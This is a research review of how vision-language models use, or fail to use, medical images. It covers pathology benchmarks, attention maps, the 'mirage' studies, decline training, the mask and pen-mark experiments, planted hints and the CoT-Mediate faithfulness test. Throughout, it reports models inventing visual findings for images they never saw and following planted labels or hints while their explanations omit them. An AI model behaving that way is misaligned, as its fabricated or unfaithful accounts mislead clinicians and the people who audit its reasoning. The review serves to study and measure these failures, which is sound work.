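| PathMMU, full test set | 48.7% / 31.0% | 17.7 | 62.9% / 44.6% | 18.3 | +0.6 |
| Average over the public sets | 47.0% / 34.4% | 12.6 | 55.4% / 43.8% | 11.6 | −1.0 |
| PathBind | 53.8% / 35.2% | 18.6 | 63.6% / 45.6% | 18.0 | −0.6 |

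On the full PathMMU test set, the gain rose slightly. An image can also add less when a model already answers more questions from the text. On the small test set, Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 69.5% of the questions without images, and adding the images reduced its errors by 30%. Patho-R1 missed 52.2% without images, and adding them reduced its errors by 29%. Pathology training seems to have left this model's use of images about the same, while its accuracy rose by 11.5 points. Reporting only the accuracy would give the impression that the model had become better at reading tissue.

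PathBind, in the last row of the table, is the team's attempt at a better test. They started with 13,139 public questions and removed those that GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Pro both answered correctly without the image, then those that at least three of five other models could answer. Pathologists reviewed the remaining 6,356 and kept 1,500. The team added 500 images in which a box marks the region that a phrase describes, and 600 new questions based on a private teaching atlas.

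Even after filtering, Gemini-3-Pro averaged 54.2% on PathBind's questions without images and GPT-5.4 averaged 50.0%, while guessing would score 25%. On the 1,500 filtered questions, their text-only accuracies add up to about 105%. The total could not exceed 100% if no remaining question could be answered by both models, so either their answers vary between runs or later editing changed some questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy to partial clues in the terminology and answer options.

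PathBind also contains the clearest evidence that the images matter. On the 120 atlas questions about diagnosis, Gemini-3-Pro scored 36.7% without images and 79.2% with them, and GPT-5.4 scored 30.8% and 70.0%. These questions are the closest to a pathologist's task, and they came from a private source, so they are less likely to be in the models' training data.

### Attention maps

Accuracy can show that an image helped, but not which part of it did. Zhang and colleagues therefore examined attention in ten open models. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier piece of input when it processes a word. The researchers gave each model an image and a phrase, such as the name of a tissue structure, and recorded the weights from the words of the phrase to each image patch. They averaged these weights over the middle third of the model's layers and marked the 20% of the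 image with the highest values. They scored the overlap between this region and the box as intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover.

On the larger part of PathBind's boxed images, the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had an IoU of 23.3%, and Patho-R1 had 17.4%. The scores are low partly because of the method. Half of the boxes cover less than 4.8% of the image, but the marked region always covers 20%, so even a region that contained the whole of a 4.8% box would score only 4.8/20, or 24%. Patho-R1's marked regions covered 55.9% of the boxed area on average, while randomly placed ones would cover about 20%, so the attention maps do contain some information about location. The comparison between models is more informative than the scores, and Patho-R1 did worse than its base model.

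Another measure describes how widely the attention is spread. If $p$ is the distribution of attention over $N$ patches and $H(p)$ is its entropy, the effective number of patches is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H(p)}.$$

A model that divides its attention equally among 50 of 1,000 patches has an effective number of 50, or 5% of the image. Every model tested scored above 90%, so the attention was nearly uniform. In most models, the maps also changed little when the team replaced the phrase with one describing a different structure.

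None of this shows that a model ignores the relevant tissue. Averaging over many attention heads (parallel sets of weights) can hide one that is sharply focused. The image encoder also mixes information between patches before the language model receives them, so a patch at the edge of the image may carry information about the center. A high weight doesn't mean that the patch affected the answer, and a tester would have to change the patch to find out, as in the occlusion tests used to check heatmaps. Finally, the attention test uses a phrase supplied by the researchers, so it does not examine the model's own rationales.

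### What an invented rationale shows

The accuracies show that the models use the images at least some of the time, and Asadi and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that the models ignore them. Gemini-3-Pro answered about 76 of every 100 public pathology questions correctly with the image and 53 or 54 without it, so at least 22 of the 76 correct answers needed the image. The others may or may not have depended on it. A model that could have guessed "carcinoma" from the question may still have based its answer on the tissue when it was given the image, just as a pathologist who expects cancer from the request form still examines the slide.

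The invented rationales show that a model can write fluent, specific, expert-sounding findings without an image, so a reader cannot treat those qualities as evidence that it used one. Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between visual descriptions written with and without images, but their methods include no blinded test in which experts tried to tell them apart.

A reader who has the slide can catch more of the invented findings, because many will be false. But some will be true anyway. When the model named the right blood cell, for example, its textbook description of that cell was mostly true. Checking such a statement against the slide confirms that it is grounded, but doesn't show whether the model got it from the slide.

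An auditor can learn more by running the model again without the image. If it produces nearly the same rationale, it did not need the image to write that text. If the rationale changes substantially or is replaced by a request for the image, the image probably contributed something to the original rationale, though not necessarily the findings it lists.

### Looking for the behavior inside the model

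*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) used this comparison to look for mirages that occur while an image is present. The researchers labeled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in nearly the same words without the image, and non-mirage-like if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the model's internal activations.

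To keep the probe from relying on the topic, the team had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. They looked for pairs of wordings about the same image in which only one led to a mirage-like response. On questions about radiology images, simple probes trained on these pairs were right 75% of the time for a model with 2 billion parameters and 72% for one with 32 billion, where chance is 50%. Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the image reached 96% to 97%. This result is less impressive than it looks because the run without the image also determined the label, so the probe may partly have detected that the model had declined to answer in that run.

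The same study provides some of the best evidence on whether a mirage can be identified from its text alone. A simple classifier trained on the words in the matched pairs of responses was right only 45% to 67% of the time.

The labels are the weak point because a model that properly uses an X-ray to identify pneumonia still gets the mirage-like label if it would have guessed pneumonia without the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their labels as heuristic and their evidence as correlational. They hypothesize two mechanisms, one in which the model forms something like a false image internally and one in which it answers directly from the question. They could not test microscope images because the models gave too few non-mirage responses on MicroVQA.

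Another approach is to check whether the image suits the question before releasing an answer. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) paired questions from ten areas, including pathology, with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind or a wrong one of another kind. Its mirage rate counts answers to unsuitable images as a share of all the pairs, so it can't exceed 75%. The rate was 57.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, 68.9% for Kimi-K3 and 72.6% for GPT-5.4, which means they answered 76%, 92% and 97% of the questions with unsuitable images. Newer versions have replaced all three models, but the three tested were more recent than those in *Mirage* and no more reliable in this respect. The counts include some harmless replies, because a model that correctly described the wrong image could still be counted.

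Asking the models first whether the image fit the question lowered the rates to 11.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.1% for Kimi-K3 and 17.7% for GPT-5.4. Miah and colleagues' detector, which measures how well the question matches the image, reached 7.5% without using the model. But it was no better than chance at detecting that one chest X-ray had been swapped for another. The equivalent error in pathology, a slide from the wrong patient, is likely to be just as hard to catch this way.

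### Training models to decline

Developers can also train models to say that an image is missing. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI removed important content from some requests during training and rewarded the model for saying it could not do the task. On questions about scientific charts with the charts removed, GPT-5's reasoning model gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for the earlier o3. Yet GPT-5 was among the models that described nonexistent images in *Mirage*. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different questions, settings and judges, but a model that reports missing charts may still fail to report missing slides.

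Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the usual training method, which rewards a model for making the reference answer probable. They compare the best model that uses the image with the best one that ignores it. The difference in their training losses is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}^{*} = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

the information that the image $V$ adds about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known. If 95% of the questions with a certain wording have the answer "yes", the image can add at most 0.29 bits per answer, compared with 1 bit if the answers are evenly split. The model then has little to gain from learning to use the image. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so nothing in them teaches the model what to do with one.

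Their method, TIDE, supplies the missing examples. It first trains the model to match questions with the right images. It then pairs each training question with its own image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of another kind, and trains the model to answer only when the image is the question's own and to decline otherwise. The team tested 15 trained versions of ten open models. Before training, the models answered as if a blank or wrong image supported the question at rates of 0.450 to 0.882. Afterward the rates were 0.029 to 0.181. Another language model judged the responses. Its labels agreed only moderately with human labels and tended to overcount mirages, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

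The training examples with unsuitable images were essential. When the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with the right images, its rate of inventing findings rose from 0.447 to 0.964. A developer who adapts a general model to pathology using only correctly matched images and answers could therefore make it more likely to invent findings.

Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind. Averaged over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate fell from 0.739 to 0.004 for blank images, but only from 0.375 to 0.244 for wrong images of the same kind. The model also refused valid images more often, at a rate of 0.148, up from 0.026. In one run of InternVL3-8B, the mirage rate fell to 0.029, the lowest of all, but the model declined to answer 44% of the questions with valid images. A hospital would have to decide how many unnecessary refusals to accept to avoid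 a report on the wrong slide.

Declining more often also doesn't mean that a model relies more on the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 47.0% of the questions with valid images correctly before training and between 45.7% and 52.6% afterward, depending on the run. Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether training made its stated reasons for those answers more faithful.

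## Changing the image: nuclear masks and handwritten labels

Removing the image shows whether a model needs it, but not what in the image the model uses. An input test can narrow this down by changing one thing in the input, leaving everything else the same, and checking whether the model's answer changes and whether its rationale mentions what the tester altered.

Suppose a model diagnoses DCIS from a patch, and the tester then writes "invasive" in the margin. If the model switches to invasive carcinoma but cites only irregular glands, its rationale omits the cause of the new answer. If it switches and mentions the note, the rationale discloses more, though the diagnosis is just as wrong. If it ignores the note and keeps its diagnosis of DCIS, it has nothing to disclose. Leaving out the note is therefore a flaw in the rationale only when the note changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava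 applied this rule in their test of written hints. They always hinted at an answer other than the model's original one, and they judged explanations only when the model switched to the hinted answer.

Some answers change even without a hint, because many models answer differently when asked the same question twice. The tester therefore also has to repeat the unchanged input. If 10% of answers differ between identical runs and 15% differ after the edit, the edit probably explains only about a third of the changes.

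The tester also has to decide how a good model would respond to each change. A hospital logo beside the tissue is poor evidence about the tumor, so it shouldn't affect the diagnosis. But if the stroma is removed, a good model might have to change its diagnosis, its reasons or at least its confidence.

### Six models and 58 nuclear masks

Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, ran a test of this second kind using 58 H&E images of breast tissue, 26 malignant and 32 benign, from a public collection at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each image comes with a mask, a two-tone picture that marks some of the cell nuclei and nothing else. In March 2026 the team gave six general-purpose models each image alone, its mask alone, and the two together, five times each in separate sessions, and collected 5,220 answers.

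The models had to choose between malignant and benign, state their confidence from 0 to 100, and pick a reason from five options: nuclear features, global structure, texture, cell distribution or uncertain guess. Güler and colleagues used fixed options because they are easy to compare and leave less room for invented details. The drawback is that the study contains no written rationales, only the categories the models picked.

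| Model | Image | Mask | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 50.3% | 100.0% |
| ChatGPT 5.3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.6% | 46.9% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 52.4% | 64.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.8% | 50.3% | 59.3% |
| Grok 4.2 | 47.2% | 47.9% | 47.6% |
| Average | 69.4% | 49.6% | 68.0% |

A program that labeled every image benign would score 55.2%. Grok labeled almost every image malignant, and Claude Haiku gave inconsistent answers on 86% of the images over five runs, so neither model had much skill for the mask to reduce. After correction for multiple tests, the drop in score from image to mask was statistically significant only for Gemini and ChatGPT.

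Güler and colleagues conclude that the models depend strongly on "visual surface features", such as color and texture, and can't use spatial structure. The experiment doesn't separate the two, because the masks remove not only color and texture but also the glands, the stroma, the inside of every nucleus and some nuclei altogether. A pathologist who needs ducts and stroma to recognize invasion might fail on these masks too, and the team didn't ask one to try. They point out that specialized programs have exceeded 96% on this collection, but those programs worked from the H&E images. Training a simple classifier on the masks alone would have better tested whether they contain enough information for a diagnosis.

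The condition with both pictures is meant to answer this objection. The team argues that the mask could only add information, so a model that integrated it should have done at least as well as before. But the nuclei in the mask are already visible in the image, so the mask added little information. Gemini had made only two errors in 290 answers and corrected both, so it had no room to improve further.

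ChatGPT did get worse with the mask, changing 42 right answers to wrong and 11 wrong answers to right. Judging by its consistency from run to run, about 32 of its 290 answers would have changed without any mask, so 53 changes is more than expected from noise alone. But when the team took the majority answer for each image, the loss was three benign images out of 32, which could be chance. The mask may well have confused ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence of a general failure to combine two kinds of image.

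The finding about confidence is better supported. Average confidence fell from 79.8 on images to 67.6 on masks, but it should have fallen much further, because the answers on masks were no better than a coin toss. On masks, the models were also slightly more confident when wrong than when right.

### Reasons that change with the evidence

In 67.5% of pairs matched by image and run number, the models picked a different reason when given the mask than when given the image. Güler and colleagues read this as a sign that the reasons describe the input rather than explain the decision.

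A faithful explanation should change when the evidence changes. A model that cites irregular chromatin in the image should not cite it again for the mask, which shows no chromatin. Taken together, the models' explanations changed in a sensible direction. They cited nuclear features in 32.1% of answers about images and 7.9% of answers about masks, while citations of cell distribution, which a mask partly shows, rose from 14.4% to 35.1%.

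The figure of 67.5% also needs a baseline. The team reports how often the diagnosis changed between repeated runs, but not how often the reason did. The overall shares allow a rough estimate. If $p_i$ is the share of image answers that cite reason $i$, two image answers drawn at random from the whole study would cite different reasons with probability

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2 = 1 - (0.459^2 + 0.321^2 + 0.144^2 + 0.066^2 + 0.010^2) \approx 0.66.$$

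So the reasons would differ about 66% of the time with no mask involved. The right baseline should be lower, because two answers from one model about one image should agree more often than two random answers. It could be much lower, in which case the masks did change many reasons. Without the right baseline, we can't tell how much of the 67.5% is due to the masks. The shift in the overall shares is safer evidence, but only about a quarter of the answers need to have changed to produce it.

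More worryingly, the models cited global structure 49.0% of the time when they saw only the mask. Güler and colleagues define this category as the arrangement of glands, stroma and tissue as a whole, and the masks show no glands or stroma. A ring of nuclei can suggest a gland, so some of these answers may be defensible. The 6.0% of answers that cited texture are harder to defend. The models described only about 2% of their answers as uncertain guesses, although their accuracy suggests they were guessing.

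The stated reasons also varied more with the model's diagnosis than with whether that diagnosis was correct. When a model was given an image and answered "benign", it cited global structure in 78.6% of the right answers and 83.6% of the wrong ones. For "malignant", it cited nuclear features in 52.7% of the right answers and 43.4% of the wrong ones. These categories would be nearly useless for detecting errors.

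Güler and colleagues also argue that the models' stated reasons may be rationalizations after the fact, because the models rarely cited texture, yet their accuracy collapsed without it. They may be right, but the masks removed too much besides texture to show that its loss caused the collapse. A model could also have counted chromatin texture as a nuclear feature.

### Gemini's near-perfect score

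The image collection dates from 2008, and copies are on public data-science sites. The training data for Gemini 3.1 Pro may have included the images and their diagnoses, which are part of the filenames. Gemini's accuracy of 99.3% is higher than the 96.7% that Güler and colleagues give as the best published result for programs built for this dataset. Without Gemini, the average accuracy on images would be 63.4%.

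The team doubts that memory alone explains the score. The masks carry the same telltale filenames, and Gemini scored 50.3% on them, so it is unlikely that Gemini simply read the diagnosis off the filename. The mask score is weaker evidence that Gemini didn't recognize the pictures, because a model could learn to associate a colorful tissue image with its diagnosis without learning anything about the sparse mask that accompanies it. Testing Gemini on comparable unpublished images would help settle the matter. If Gemini did recognize the images, none of the substantive reasons on the list could have been faithful.

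### Handwritten labels and invented logos

Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues (2024) ran the opposite kind of test in *A pen mark is all you need*, leaving the tissue unchanged and adding something beside it. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025.

Pathologists often write on glass slides, for example to note how many lymph nodes contain tumor or to mark a region for genetic testing. The team screened 3,795 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, and found pen marks on an average of 11.6% of them, ranging from 0.9% of ovarian cancer slides to 32.8% of prostate cancer slides. At five German pathology institutes, 18.1% of slides had marks, and two thirds of those included readable text. Roughly one in eight slides in routine work may therefore have writing that a model can read.

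The team tested Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in late 2024. The models had to give the stage of 14 colorectal cancers, count the affected lymph nodes on 13 slides from breast cancer patients, and name the likely mutation in 15 thyroid cancers. Every slide came in three versions, with a correct handwritten label, a wrong one, or none. For stages and lymph nodes, the wrong label was at least two steps away from the correct answer.

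Without labels, average accuracy was 52% for the stage, 31% for the lymph nodes and 64% for the mutation. All three models scored 0% with a wrong label, while both Claude models scored 100% and GPT-4o scored 84% with a correct one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had identified 93% of the thyroid cancer mutations from the tissue, so it could do the task, but it still got every one wrong when the label was wrong.

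A handwritten label usually records what a pathologist has already found, so a model can reasonably give it some weight, as Clusmann and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also tested a much weaker clue. They invented a "National Ovarian Cancer Center" and a "National Prostate Cancer Center", put one of the two logos in the corner of 30 slides of ovarian and prostate cancer, and had the models choose among five organs.

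| Model | No logo | Misleading logo | Matching logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 30% | 9% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 7% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-4o did no better than chance without a logo. A model that can't read the tissue loses little accuracy by guessing that a slide from a prostate center is a prostate slide, so GPT-4o's result reflects its inability to read the tissue as much as its susceptibility to the logo. The Claude models had more accuracy to lose, at least on prostate cancer, where both scored 58% without a logo.

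A warning in the prompt barely helped. When the team told the models to look only at the tissue because labels could mislead them, accuracy with misleading labels and logos rose from 4.2% to 4.7% for Claude 3 Opus and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stayed at 0% for GPT-4o. With correct labels and logos, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 91% to 100%, whereas one would expect it to fall if the model had stopped reading them.

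The study doesn't show whether a rationale would have mentioned the label, because the prompts demanded only a bare answer. In the three label tasks, the models also had to write a 1 if they noticed anything inconsistent or unusual in the image, and otherwise a 0. Only in the mutation task did they write a 1 significantly more often for wrong labels than for unlabeled slides. Even that result is hard to interpret, because the prompt asked about features that don't fit a typical slide, and pen marks are not unusual on slides. Clusmann and colleagues suspect that a model could follow a label and then attribute its answer to the tissue, perhaps with a convincing medical explanation. The tests with planted hints make this plausible, but their experiment demonstrates only that models can follow the label.

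They also tested only marks with a readable message. Of the marked slides in the German institutes, 44.7% had an outlined region of tissue, and an outline can influence a model without stating a diagnosis. Explanations may mention such marks less often than readable ones. In the tests by Balasubramanian and colleagues, reasoning models almost never mentioned a thicker line around one of the boxes in an image.

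### Newer models and planted cues

The three models in the label study are more than two years old. EKFZ for Digital Health, one of the institutes behind the study, says in its statement *Potential weakness of popular AI models* that models trained specifically on pathology are presumably less prone to the problem, but the team had not tested any. Training on pathology does not guarantee that a model uses the slide. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the pathology model SlideChat answered 74.8% of one set of questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it.

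For general models, the closest later evidence comes from tests that used no tissue images. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added lines such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 written medical exam questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

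In the same study, the right answer in the worked examples before some questions was always option B, which could have led the models to choose B again. No explanation mentioned this pattern, but the omission was harmless because the pattern had hardly any influence. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of these cases.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues then tested newer commercial models, combining wrong written hints with misleading marks in the image. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without the cues.

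| Task | Model | Followed the cues | Followed them without mentioning either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon colors | GPT-6 Luna | 12 of 34 | 6 |
| Polygon colors | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15 of 36 | 2 |
| Polygon colors | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20 of 42 | 0 |
| Recolored photographs | GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 48 | 0 |
| Recolored photographs | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 49 | 0 |
| Art style or visual similarity | GPT-6 Luna | 19 of 22 | 19 |
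| Art style or visual similarity | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19 of 21 | 4 |

These samples are too small, and the conditions too varied, to rank the models, but they show that models were still susceptible to planted cues. The models almost never followed the cues in ordinary photographs but usually did when comparing artistic styles or overall resemblance. Judging a tumor's architecture seems closer to the second kind of task, though only a test on tissue could confirm that a label would influence the models as much there. The same GPT model silently followed the cues 19 times out of 22 on one task and ignored them completely on another, so a model that ignores cues in photographs still needs to be tested on slides.

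Another of their experiments resembles reading a slide with a colleague's note on it. Using the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the team compared a plain written hint with one described as coming from an earlier annotator and possibly incorrect. The model followed 43 of 49 misleading hints in both versions. With the plain hint, 39 of the 49 answers were silent errors, in which the model followed the hint but its explanation did not mention it. With the warning, only 5 were. An auditor who checked only whether explanations disclosed the hint would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was wrong just as often.

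Asking for disclosure had similarly mixed results. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to list its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues, its silent errors on 40 polygon questions fell from 6 to 0, but it still followed the cues 39 times. On 65 recolored photographs, the same instruction raised errors from 54 to 62.

### Deciding whether an explanation admits a cue

These disclosure rates all depend on how the explanations are read. Afolabi and colleagues used a program to search for set phrases, and they checked samples of its output by hand. Because the program can miss subtle disclosures, they treat their rates as lower bounds. Zaman and Srivastava preferred to use a language model as the judge, partly because an explanation can include the words of a hint without any indication that the hint mattered.

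Rahimiakbar and colleagues also used a language model to judge acknowledgment, and had two people check 100 responses. The two agreed on 91.2% of the judgments about written hints and 86.4% of those about marks in the image. After they resolved their disagreements, the language model matched them on all 58 written hints and 54 of 55 image marks. The study used a generous rule that counted any explicit reference to a cue as acknowledgment, even a rejection of it.

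Medical cues are probably harder to score. If a tester plants the note "suspected pneumonia" and the explanation says that the findings fit the clinical suspicion, it takes some medical judgment to decide whether this admits the note's influence or is just how radiologists write. In *Evaluating reasoning faithfulness in medical vision-language models using multimodal perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2025) planted cues in tests on chest X-rays and had radiologists validate the scoring of whether the explanations admitted them. A label study on tissue that collected rationales would need pathologists in the same role. Their approval would show that the scores reflect what the explanations say, but showing that a cue changed the answer would still require a comparison with the unmarked image.

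### Changing the evidence that a rationale cites

Planted labels can expose an influence that a rationale omits, but testing the reasons it does give requires changing the features it cites. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a way to do this with ordinary photographs. The tester picks out the visual features cited in an explanation and has an image-editing model alter them, for example by turning seagulls into pigeons. The model under test then answers and explains again. Its new answer should fit the edited picture, with an explanation based on what the picture now shows.

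Afolabi and colleagues did something similar with text. They had each model quote the phrases from the exam question that supported its reasoning, then blacked out one phrase at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. They take this as a sign that many of the stated steps did not cause the answer, but a medical case often contains several clues to the same disease. If a child has silver hair, pale skin and recurrent infections, a model can still reach the diagnosis when any one of these is removed, even if it used all three. The team acknowledges that deleting single phrases gives only a lower bound on their influence.

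The paper also reports that deletions helped more often than they hurt, but this is misleading because overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points. It compares the share of deletions that corrected the answer when a model had been wrong with the share that spoiled the answer when the model had been right, and each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers.

Chest X-rays are the easiest medical images to test in this way. According to *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026), they are the only kind with both expert markings of the relevant regions and a public program for editing one region at a time. The researchers edited the expert-marked region and kept only the cases where the edit confirmed that the region drove the model's answer, so they could judge explanations against a known cause. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without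 Grounding*, used the cruder method of hiding parts of the X-ray to see which ones changed the answer. None of the models they tested both used the image and concentrated its attention on the parts that mattered.

*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) argues that faithfully editing whole-slide images is impractical, because models process a slide as thousands of separate tiles and a realistic change would have to be biologically consistent across them. Single patches are easier to edit. A tester can cover only the nuclei or only the stroma, and cover an equally large area of background as a control. This would have separated several of the things that the masks in the study by Güler and colleagues removed together.

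## Editing the explanation: the CoT-Mediate test

To test whether a rationale's sentence about nuclei played any part in the model's diagnosis, a tester has to change the sentence and leave the image unchanged. Covering the nuclei in a patch can only show whether the model uses them.

*Position, Not Provenance* introduced CoT-Mediate, a test for medical models, in July 2026. The test changes one clinical fact in a model's own rationale, gives the rationale back to the model and checks whether the answer changes to match. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) Lanham and colleagues had already inserted mistakes into the reasoning of text-only models. CoT-Mediate extends the idea to medical images and predicts which answer the changed reasoning should lead to.

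The test checks how much a model's rationale mediates its answer. An image can influence the answer directly, or it can influence the rationale, which then influences the answer. The rationale mediates the answer to the extent that the image's influence passes through it. If editing the rationale never changes the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on it.

### One changed fact

The team tested two open models, LLaVA-Med (whose language model has 7 billion parameters) and Google's MedGemma (with 4 billion). Each answered 1,000 questions from VQA-RAD, a collection of clinicians' questions about roughly 315 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. The main results cover only the half of the questions that have a fixed set of answers, nearly always yes or no.

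The model receives an image and a question and writes a rationale and an answer. GPT-4o-mini then changes one detail of the rationale that matters to the question. The detail can be a side (left or right), the presence of a finding, its severity, size, location or density, or the diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini also supplies the implied answer, which is the answer a reader would give from the edited text alone. In one case, LLaVA-Med wrote that "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged". If the question was whether the heart is enlarged, changing this to "normal in size" implies the answer "no".

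As a control, GPT-4o-mini also rewords each original rationale without changing any clinical fact. If rewording alone often changed the answer, a change after the edit would be weak evidence that the edited content caused it.

The team inserted the edited text in two ways. In re-prompting, the model receives the image and question again, with the edited text labeled as evidence and an instruction to base its answer only on that text. In prefix-forcing, the team puts the edited text where the model's own reasoning would be, and the model adds only the answer. Prefix-forcing requires full control over the model's input, so the team used open models.

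In both cases, the baseline is the answer the model gives when its original rationale is inserted the same way. This baseline was necessary because MedGemma's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 80.8% to 71.8% when it was given its own unedited rationale as evidence.

### Three outcomes and a score

An item is eligible if the implied answer differs from this comparison answer. The model can then do one of three things. It can give the implied answer ("faithful mediation"), keep its earlier answer ("decoupled") or give some other answer ("reactive-incoherent"). The Mediation Faithfulness Score is the share of eligible items with the first outcome:

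$$\text{MFS} = \frac{N_{\text{followed}}}{N_{\text{eligible}}}.$$

With prefix-forcing, LLaVA-Med had 479 eligible items. It followed the edit on about 352, kept its answer on 114 and did neither on 13, so its score is 352/479, or 73.5%. Most of the 13 were questions such as whether an abnormality is bright or dark on the scan, where the scoring program checked for a yes or no.

On yes-or-no questions, requiring the implied answer is no stricter than requiring any change of answer, because the eligibility rule ensures that the only other answer is the implied one. The team says the requirement is stricter because a coin flip could pass the weaker test, but that would be true only of questions with many possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, an edit that merely confused the model into switching would count as faithful mediation. The paraphrases rule out confusion from new wording, but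 the team didn't test edits to clinical facts that have no bearing on the question.

### The same model, mostly unfaithful or mostly faithful

| | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the edit, re-prompting | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Followed the edit, prefix-forcing | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Changed its answer after a paraphrase, re-prompting | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Changed its answer after a paraphrase, prefix-forcing | 3.3% | 0.5% |
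| Changed its answer after the edit, re-prompting | 36.3% | 55.9% |
| The same, with a gray square instead of the image | 38.7% | 68.3% |

Paraphrases changed at most 3.3% of the answers, so rewording alone does not explain the effect of the edits. The size of that effect depends on the method, at least for LLaVA-Med. An auditor who used only re-prompting would conclude that LLaVA-Med's answers mostly don't depend on its stated reasons, while prefix-forcing alone would lead to the opposite conclusion.

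The team infers that a re-prompting score is a lower bound on how much the rationale matters, but the evidence comes almost entirely from LLaVA-Med. On the items eligible under both methods, MedGemma's scores differed by 4.9 points (p = 0.036). The team states that every effect it claims survives a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. MedGemma's difference would not survive, because two comparisons would already lower the threshold to 0.025, and the study made more than two.

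LLaVA-Med's low re-prompting score seems to reflect poor use of text in that part of the prompt, whatever the image showed. With a gray square in place of the image and an instruction to use only the text, the model still kept its earlier answer on 61% of the items. The team's explanation is that the model weighs the supplied text against what it sees in the image, but then it should have given way to the text once the image was gone. Calling those answers "decoupled" suggests that something in the image was driving them, and for most of them there is no sign of that.

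MedGemma behaved more as expected. Removing the image raised the share of changed answers by 12.4 points, so the image had been preventing the false text from changing some answers. The team describes this as greater reliance on text when the image is missing. That is correct, but it is not in itself a fault, since the model had no other information to use. The corresponding rise for LLaVA-Med, 2.4 points, had a p-value of 0.03 and would not remain significant after the correction either.

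The source named for the text also affected LLaVA-Med's answers. A further experiment dropped the instruction to rely on the text and varied only its label. LLaVA-Med adopted the implied answer on 34.3% of items when the label was "Evidence", about 24% when it named a senior radiologist or a medical student, and 16.0% when it read "Your own earlier finding". The team attributes the whole drop from 34.3% to 16.0% to the last label and suggests that the model checks its own claims more closely. But more than half of that drop also appeared with either human source. MedGemma's rates stayed between 42.5% and 46.9%.

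LLaVA-Med therefore scores 16.0% when a tester tells it "you wrote this", but 73.5% when the same text is put where the model's own explanation would go. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a simpler test. It edits a text model's explanation to support another answer, supplies it in a new session and calls the explanation faithful if the model switches to that answer. A low score on such a test may reflect how the model treats supplied text in general rather than an unfaithful explanation.

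### Which facts the answers followed

Among the kinds of edit with a reasonable sample, both models most reliably followed those about the presence of a finding. With prefix-forcing, the rates were 86.0% for LLaVA-Med and 74.3% for MedGemma. The rationale also comes closest to stating the answer in these edits. For example, if the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the rationale describes an enlarged heart, the model only has to copy the answer.

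Such edits made up about 60% of LLaVA-Med's eligible items and 42% of MedGemma's, so they raise the overall scores. LLaVA-Med followed about 55% of all other edits, and MedGemma about 52%. Those figures are probably a better guide to diagnosis, where the model has to combine several findings to reach a conclusion that isn't stated in any of them.

LLaVA-Med followed 1 of 29 left-right edits with re-prompting and 5 of 29 with prefix-forcing. MedGemma followed 10 of 38 with re-prompting and 18 of 38 (47.4%) with prefix-forcing. The team says both models followed left-right edits least under both methods, but MedGemma with prefix-forcing followed edits about density (38.5%) and location (42.1%) less often. The samples are too small to rank these three attributes. LLaVA-Med's weakness on left-right edits is clear, and it is worrying in radiology, where a wrong side can lead to surgery on a healthy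 organ.

Within a patch of tissue, location often matters, for example in separating DCIS from invasive carcinoma, while side rarely does. The two models in this study followed only 12 of 22 and 16 of 38 location edits, which is not encouraging, although those edits concerned organs and regions on scans.

### What a high score leaves open

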